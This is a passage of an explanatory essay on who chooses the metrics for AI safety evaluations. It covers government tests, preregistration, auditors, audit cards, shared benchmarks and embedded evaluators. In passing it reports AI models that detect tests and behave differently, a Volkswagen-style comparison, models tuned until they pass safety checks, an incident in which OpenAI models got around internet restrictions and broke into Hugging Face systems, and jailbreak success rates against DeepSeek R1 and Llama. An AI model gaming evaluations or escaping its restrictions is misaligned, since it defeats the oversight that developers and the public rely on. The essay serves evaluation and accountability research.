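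The choice of comparison models matters more. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and it blocked none of them. Attacks also succeeded 96% of the time against Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek therefore looks fairly ordinary compared with Llama, though it looks like an outlier compared with the best-protected American models.

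The test of state narratives is the clearest case of a government choosing a metric to suit its interests. CAISI ran no matching test of agreement with misleading claims by the American government, so the results could show bias in only one direction. A Chinese institute could test only for agreement with American claims and publish an equally accurate ratio. Buyers still have good reason to want the result, because a model that repeats official falsehoods misleads its users. But "four times as many" could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%, so judging the size of the problem requires the underlying rates.

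CAISI did at least publish its methods and results, so critics could dispute them. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could test the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, and OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an October analysis in Lawfare, calls the result licensing in practice.

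As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Keeping test questions secret is sensible, because developers could train on them, but it is harder to defend hiding which hazards are tested and what counts as passing. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials hold every company to the same threshold, or whether a delay reflects a dangerous result or a political dispute.

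### Attempts at a shared method

Government institutes have tried to agree on how to test, which would make it harder for any one of them to tailor an evaluation. Their international network has run joint tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents in July 2025. When institutes run the same test, they can see how much their own settings affect the score before a law or a release decision depends on that score.

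ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government for the network, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, how they scored it, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87% would not show that it was better. If a regulator set a pass mark of 85% on that test, models would often pass or fail by chance.

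The Canadian post also calls for evaluators, including government agencies, to disclose their position and interests. By that standard, CAISI should have stated prominently in its report that the White House had asked for the narratives test and that CAISI's parent department promotes American technology.

ISED describes its advice as consistent with NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks. Under that draft, evaluators should define their objective before choosing a benchmark, and then plan, run, analyse and report the test accordingly. This order makes it harder to pick a convenient test and find a purpose for it afterwards. But neither document is binding, and an evaluator can follow both and still choose to test for a hazard that suits its employer.

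### Prescribed tests or the developer's choice

A law could go further and name the tests. Buyers could then compare companies directly, and a regulator would only have to check whether a developer had run the required test and how its model scored. Under the EU code, the regulator may have to prove that a developer's chosen method fell short of the state of the art. The code defines this as the forefront of research, and experts can argue for a long time about whether a method meets that standard.

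Named tests go out of date quickly, however, because many benchmarks saturate within two years. The EU code's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, which would be too slow for a list of benchmarks. If lawmakers had required METR's time-horizon tasks in early 2026, the rule would have depended on tasks that METR itself considered nearly saturated.

Companies can also tailor their products to a fixed test. Regulators in the United States and Europe long measured car emissions with standard laboratory routines. In 2015 American officials revealed that Volkswagen's software detected the routine and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. Some AI models already detect tests and behave differently in them, so a developer wouldn't need to write such software. The Canadian post warns that overly rigid approaches can encourage gaming, and advises evaluators to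 withhold a large share of their test questions.

Letting developers choose the metrics has advantages. They know their models best, can replace a bad test within weeks, and have found hazards that no law mentioned. But the same freedom allowed OpenAI to stop tracking persuasion, and it lets every company set the threshold it will later have to meet.

Lawmakers could require a small common set of tests for the gravest hazards, with hidden questions that a public body replaces regularly, and let developers add their own tests. The common set would allow comparisons between companies, and the additional tests could catch what it missed. For this to work, companies would have to trust whoever writes the hidden questions. DeepSeek would have little reason to accept a secret test from CAISI alone, nor would an American developer have much reason to accept one from the Chinese government. Both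 might more readily accept a test that institutes in several countries had written and run together.

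## Proposals to let critics and the public choose the metrics

Even if several governments wrote a common test, it would cover only a few hazards, and developers would still choose most of their own metrics. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) traces this control to the information evaluations require. Frontier companies hold the data and logs and control access to the models, so they largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret it. Researchers and evaluators have proposed several ways to take some of these decisions away from the companies.

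### Fixing the plan before the test

The simplest proposal is preregistration, in which the evaluator deposits a dated plan with an outside registry before testing. The plan names the exact model, the tests, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the result that would count as a warning. The evaluator then publishes the result of every planned test and explains any departure from the plan. Readers could then tell whether a developer that reports passing eight safety tests ran only those eight, or ran ten and left out two failures.

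Medicine has tried, on a large scale, making researchers declare a trial's main outcome in advance. In 2015 the health researchers Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when the declaration was required, only two found one. Other changes, such as better standard care for comparison groups, may explain some of the drop.

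Batalis argues that AI safety evaluations are experiments too, and gives a laboratory example of a problem that planning could catch. A biologist who finds less of a certain protein in treated cells might conclude that the treatment suppresses its production, when the cells could be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. If the biologist had to write down beforehand which result would support which claim, they might notice this problem in time to add another experiment.

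A plan also ties the results to one model. According to Branford and Kraft, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If Meta had registered a single model, anyone could have seen that the team used others.

Some of this already happens. The STREAM standard for reports on weapons tests recommends that developers state what evidence would have overturned their conclusions, and Anthropic's September system card gives scores that the company would have considered notable. But Anthropic published those scores together with the results, so outsiders can't confirm whether it set them before seeing the results. Neither the EU code nor the American state laws set up a public registry of planned tests.

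A registry would be easier to cheat in AI than in medicine. A developer can run a benchmark overnight, see that its model does well, and then register the test as if it hadn't been run yet. A drug company can't secretly do the same with a large trial, which takes years and needs thousands of patients. Preventing this in AI requires tests that the developer could not have run beforehand. Preregistration also can't cover hazards that nobody has thought of, though evaluators can report unplanned findings separately and label them as exploratory.

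### Picking the tests after the model is finished

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a related problem with Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. The card describes running the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training and using the results to guide the training. nostalgebraist suspects an unstated rule that training continues until enough of the tests pass. Under such a rule, the released version is guaranteed to pass most of the tests, so its results are good evidence that the training worked on those tests but much weaker evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

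An outsider could avoid this by choosing the tests after the model can no longer change. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post on LessWrong, describes part of such a procedure. The developer submits a nearly final model to an outside auditor at least a week before release, and the auditor agrees to publish the results at launch. If the developer wants the auditor to use a particular harness, the auditor also runs a standard one and reports both scores.

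In that version, the developer still tells the auditor which tests to run. The auditor could instead draw them at random from a large pool. If the pool has 50 tests and the developer has tuned its model to ten of them, a random draw of ten will include only two of those on average.

Even a fair draw can miss a serious problem. If the model fails badly on three of the 50 tests, there is about a 50% chance that the ten drawn will include none of them. The auditor also has to confirm that customers get the model it tested, which Chatbot Arena failed to do for Llama 4. A week leaves little time to investigate unexpected results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get little time, information or access to the model. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't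 specify what that means in practice.

### Letting an opponent choose

An opponent, such as a competitor or a campaign group, would not draw tests at random but would look for the three bad ones. Suppose a model's failure rates on five safety metrics are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 20%:

| Who chooses | What they publish | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Average of the two best results | 1.5% |
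| Neutral evaluator | Average of all five | 6% |
| Opponent | The worst result | 20% |

All three figures are accurate. The developer can lower the neutral one without changing the model. Adding five easy tests with failure rates of 1% each cuts the average from 6% to 3.5%, but the opponent still reports 20%. The main attraction of letting an opponent choose is that adding easy tests can't lower the worst failure rate.

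The danger is that the opponent will exaggerate. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% on each of 20 metrics, and each test has 100 prompts. Chance alone will spread the 20 measured rates out. This is the same best-of-many effect that inflated scores on Chatbot Arena, except that an opponent publishes the worst result:

| Who chooses | First result, on average | Same metric with 100 new prompts, on average |
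|---|---|---|
| Developer, picking the lowest of 20 | 1.4% | 5% |
| Opponent, picking the highest of 20 | 9.4% | 5% |

The second column shows the remedy. Each side chooses a metric from the first round, someone retests it on fresh prompts of the same kind, and only the retest counts. Both sides then average 5%, because the luck that got the metric chosen doesn't carry over to the fresh prompts.

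A real weakness will usually show up again in the second test. If the model's true failure rate on the opponent's metric is 20%, it will fail at least 12 of the 100 new prompts about 99% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, it will fail that many only about 0.4% of the time. A rule that upholds the opponent's complaint at 12 or more failures would therefore rarely reject a complaint when the true rate is 20%, or uphold one when it is 5%.

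For this to work, a third party has to supply the new prompts, and the opponent can have only one retest. An opponent who could keep retesting until the number looked bad would again be picking a result that may be due to chance. The developer also must not patch the model between the two rounds, or at least the third party should test both versions. Otherwise a quick fix could make a correct complaint look wrong.

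Fresh data doesn't show whether a metric matters. A government should worry if a model fails on 20% of requests for working malware, but not if it fails on 20% of requests for rude limericks. An opponent could honestly report either as the model's worst safety result. A partial solution is to make opponents name the developer's claim that their metric contradicts, and to let the developer reply alongside. The limerick result would be irrelevant if the developer had claimed only that its model won't help with serious crimes.

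Opponents already choose some tests informally. Johann Rehberger chose his own attack on Claude Code's auto mode, and bug bounties pay outsiders to find weaknesses. But outsiders can usually attack only the public product.

### Independent auditors and audit cards

Brundage and colleagues want professional auditors to be free to define metrics and to see what companies keep private, such as training processes, records of internal decisions and the insides of models. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do audits at the third or fourth level. An audit's conclusions would expire when its assumptions stopped holding, for example after a major change to the model.

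The auditors would cover some subjects that developers' frameworks often leave out. One of the paper's four risk categories is social harm that emerges from use, including addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. An auditor responsible for that category might have asked OpenAI to test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

Auditors need income, though, and Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the findings removes only the most obvious pressure. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that the field's independence and its science are both open to question. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies, standard contracts, and a public body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that would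 make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which would be obvious candidates for the new auditing work.

Branford and Kraft describe a case in which readers couldn't take a financial tie into account because they didn't know about it. The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that OpenAI used to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, and the two organisations had agreed to keep this secret until o3 came out. OpenAI had also promised not to train on the questions, but only verbally. Branford and Kraft call the case a scandal. The secrecy partly justifies that description, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise or that o3's score was wrong.

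An audit card would have required disclosure. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard form for the context of an evaluation, which a developer or auditor could publish separately or inside a model report. To see how much of this information evaluators already gave, they scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, with 0 for nothing, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account:

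| What the card asks for | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested, and for what purpose | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Independent review, and how to request corrections | 1.10 |
| The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Assumptions behind the evaluation | 0.56 |
| Access to the model, time and money | 0.35 |
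| How the evaluators got the job, and who paid them | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports had anything on the last item, and all three came from developers (two from Google and one from Cohere). The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, the outside evaluators whose independence matters most to readers, all scored zero on it. METR has since become much more open, as its disclosures about GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic show.

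Like STREAM, an audit card covers only reporting. An evaluator who wrote "nobody reviewed this work" and explained why would get full marks for review. Critics could fairly call that paperwork, but it takes little effort, and a reader who knows that the developer picked the tests and paid the tester can take both into account.

### Sharing the choice among many parties

Auditors and opponents are still small groups of specialists. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tried a broader process for AILuminate, a safety benchmark first released in full in December 2024. A working group of companies, academics and civil-society organisations agreed on 12 categories of hazard and a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons keeps some of the prompts hidden so that developers can't train on them.

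Most of the grades compare a system with a reference made from other models. In the first version, a system with fewer than half as many violations as the reference got "Very Good", and one with roughly as many got "Good". A chatbot that breaks the rules 1.9% of the time would get "Very Good" against a reference that breaks them 4% of the time. If MLCommons later adopted a reference that breaks them 2% of the time, the same chatbot would get only "Good". Relative grades raise the standard as the industry improves, but a customer who wants to know how often the chatbot fails also needs its violation rate.

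One objection is that the consortium's members include companies such as Google and Meta, which also build the models it might grade. A committee that works by consensus may also drop a hazard that a few important members would rather not test. But no single company can quietly change the hazards, prompts or grades when its new model does badly, as it can with its own private test.

Participatory design would go further and involve the people whom a model might harm, before anyone writes a test. One benchmark developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed suggested using safety benchmarks to build such methods into evaluation. Members of the public could decide which harms deserve testing and how much each kind of error matters. Experts would still have to design the tests themselves, such as one for nerve agents.

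Consulting the public would move the choice of metric to whoever decides how to combine people's answers. In the comparison at the start, the cautious model was better than the more permissive one only if a harmful answer counted as more than seven wrongful refusals, given equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Suppose three citizens choose weights of 2, 5 and 50 for a harmful answer. The average, 19, favours the cautious model, but the median, 5, favours the permissive one, as would a vote between the two models.

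### When averaging hides the people affected

Even experts often disagree. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on mental health, said clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm in their own field. His team held training sessions and group discussions and had its experts label the data several times to get enough agreement. He and another interviewee saw disagreement as an obstacle to a valid benchmark. Other interviewees found it informative, because people from different backgrounds recognise different stereotypes.

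Most benchmarks reflect the first view in practice. Li and colleagues report that, for 94% of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues, the developers disclosed uncertainty about the labels. The developers often dealt with it by setting a minimum level of agreement and excluding borderline items, which leaves the cases that people find easy.

Worse, a small group's objection may not even make an item borderline. Suppose 1,000 people judge a chatbot's joke about an ethnic minority, and 100 of them belong to that minority:

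| Raters | Number | Rated the joke harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 (12.5%) |

Since 87.5% of the raters see no harm, a benchmark that requires 80% agreement would keep the joke and label it harmless, and a model that told such jokes would get full marks. If the benchmark gave the two groups equal weight, the average share objecting would be 42.5%, and the joke would still pass a majority vote. Only separate rates for each group show that four-fifths of the people the joke is about object to it.

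The same thing can happen with test items. Branford and Kraft cite an experiment showing that an average can hide a model's weaknesses in areas that make up a small part of a benchmark. They also cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which contained too many questions about men and Western places. A model could do poorly on questions about African women, for example, with almost no effect on its score.

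Publishing results by group can produce misleading findings by chance, just as letting an opponent search many metrics can. Suppose 20 groups of ten people rate a harmless remark, and each person has a 10% chance of calling it harmful. There is a 77% chance that three or more people in at least one group will object, and someone could then report that at least 30% of that group found the remark harmful. Using larger groups reduces this problem, as does asking new members of the group that objected. In the joke example, a second sample would almost certainly object too.

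Separate rates would show readers which group a developer had overruled, but the developer would still have to choose whose view should prevail. If one religious group finds criticism of its leaders harmful and another finds it harmful to suppress that criticism, a model can't satisfy both.

### Publishing the underlying evidence

Another approach is for the developer or evaluator to choose a metric but publish enough information for others to calculate a different one. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for this in assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to form hypotheses, look for many kinds of evidence, and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would have to trust the investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult questions.

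Cotra expects several benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress than its employees do, could help set standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less from hiring a friendly one.

METR came close to this in its August report on an incident involving OpenAI models. During internal testing, the models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its code or the prompts it used in the analysis. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as Cotra can.

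Brundage and colleagues doubt that transparency is enough for the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. METR's November assessment of Anthropic supports their doubt, because Anthropic's redactions prevented the public from reproducing METR's conclusion.

The two proposals fit together fairly well. Auditors can examine the confidential material, publish the rest, and list what is missing, as METR did in November. People disagree more sharply about what the investigators should investigate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company try to verify or falsify the company's own safety claims. Cotra thinks it is too early for that, because most of the claims are too vague to verify and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

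Apollo's method requires companies to make claims precise enough to be disproved, but it also lets them choose what the claims are about. If a company claims that its model doesn't sabotage code and makes no claim about whether it deceives its overseers, an evaluator who only checks claims will never look at deception. Cotra's investigators could, so their approach is better for finding what a company has overlooked. Once a company has made a specific promise, Apollo's checks are easier to standardise and compare.

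### What developers offer instead

Developers have also made proposals. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on November 13, 2026, recommends ways to design, run and report these tests. Anthropic writes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on "a set of evals someone built", and that good evals are hard to build.

Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing, given a specific input. The input might come from someone who wants to hurt themselves or who needs to know the correct dose of a drug. But people disagree about what the right thing is, as with Fable 5.1's advice on safer injection, so a drugs charity and a developer could both design, run and report a test well and still reach opposite results.

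Anthropic has separate criteria for outside researchers who build wellbeing evaluations. It asks them to compare automated graders with human experts and publish how often the two agree, to read a sample of the conversations themselves, and to test a consumer chatbot rather than the bare model if their claim is about the chatbot. These are good rules for anyone, including an opponent, but they improve a test only after someone has chosen what it should measure.

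Developers mainly offer outside evaluators access to their systems. METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, because it can't publish everything itself. It says they need expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

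OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and hopes the first phase will lead to the fuller access Altman promised.

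The main objection is that access alone does not give evaluators evidence, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results of such access are useful. Suppose a company has records of a million agent sessions and an evaluator has time to read 1,000. If 20 of the million contain sabotage and the evaluator picks at random, there is about a 98% chance of missing all 20. The evaluator needs to know what to search for, have enough staff and computing power to search, and be free to publish the findings.

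Apollo Research, which has a stake in the issue as one of OpenAI's assessors, warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Evaluators have the least control over the last of these, because the company decides what to do with the findings.

### Whether outside findings change anything

Letting critics choose the metrics would do little good if developers ignored the results. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public evidence of what companies do with evaluation results. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

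| Stage of the analysis | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for a significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

Only 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%, led a company to publish a specific measure and explicitly credit the finding. The measure could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

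A study of public records can't show how often companies acted. A developer may fix a weakness quietly to avoid drawing attackers to it, or fix it without crediting the outsider. It may also have found the problem first. If developers had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57%, and the public record would look the same. Anthropic's September updates to auto mode, for example, came soon after Rehberger's report, but outsiders can't tell whether the report prompted them.

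The 14% figure can also overstate safety, because a company can announce a fix that doesn't work. Even a perfect record of responses couldn't show what would have happened without the outside finding. The study does show that the public usually can't tell whether a company has acted on a serious warning. That is a problem in itself, since customers may keep using a product with a known weakness.

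Casper also co-wrote the papers on audit cards, frontier AI auditing and external access, so much of the case for outside scrutiny comes from a small group of researchers who already favoured it. The counts may still be right, but a developer could reasonably ask someone else to repeat the coding, particularly the judgements about which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate.

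Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. A regulator could, for example, give a developer 30 days to say whether it accepts each significant finding and what it has changed. The reply would be confidential if publishing it would help attackers. The original evaluator would then test the updated model on new prompts. The regulator could publish how many findings each company had accepted, rejected and fixed, without revealing how the attacks worked.
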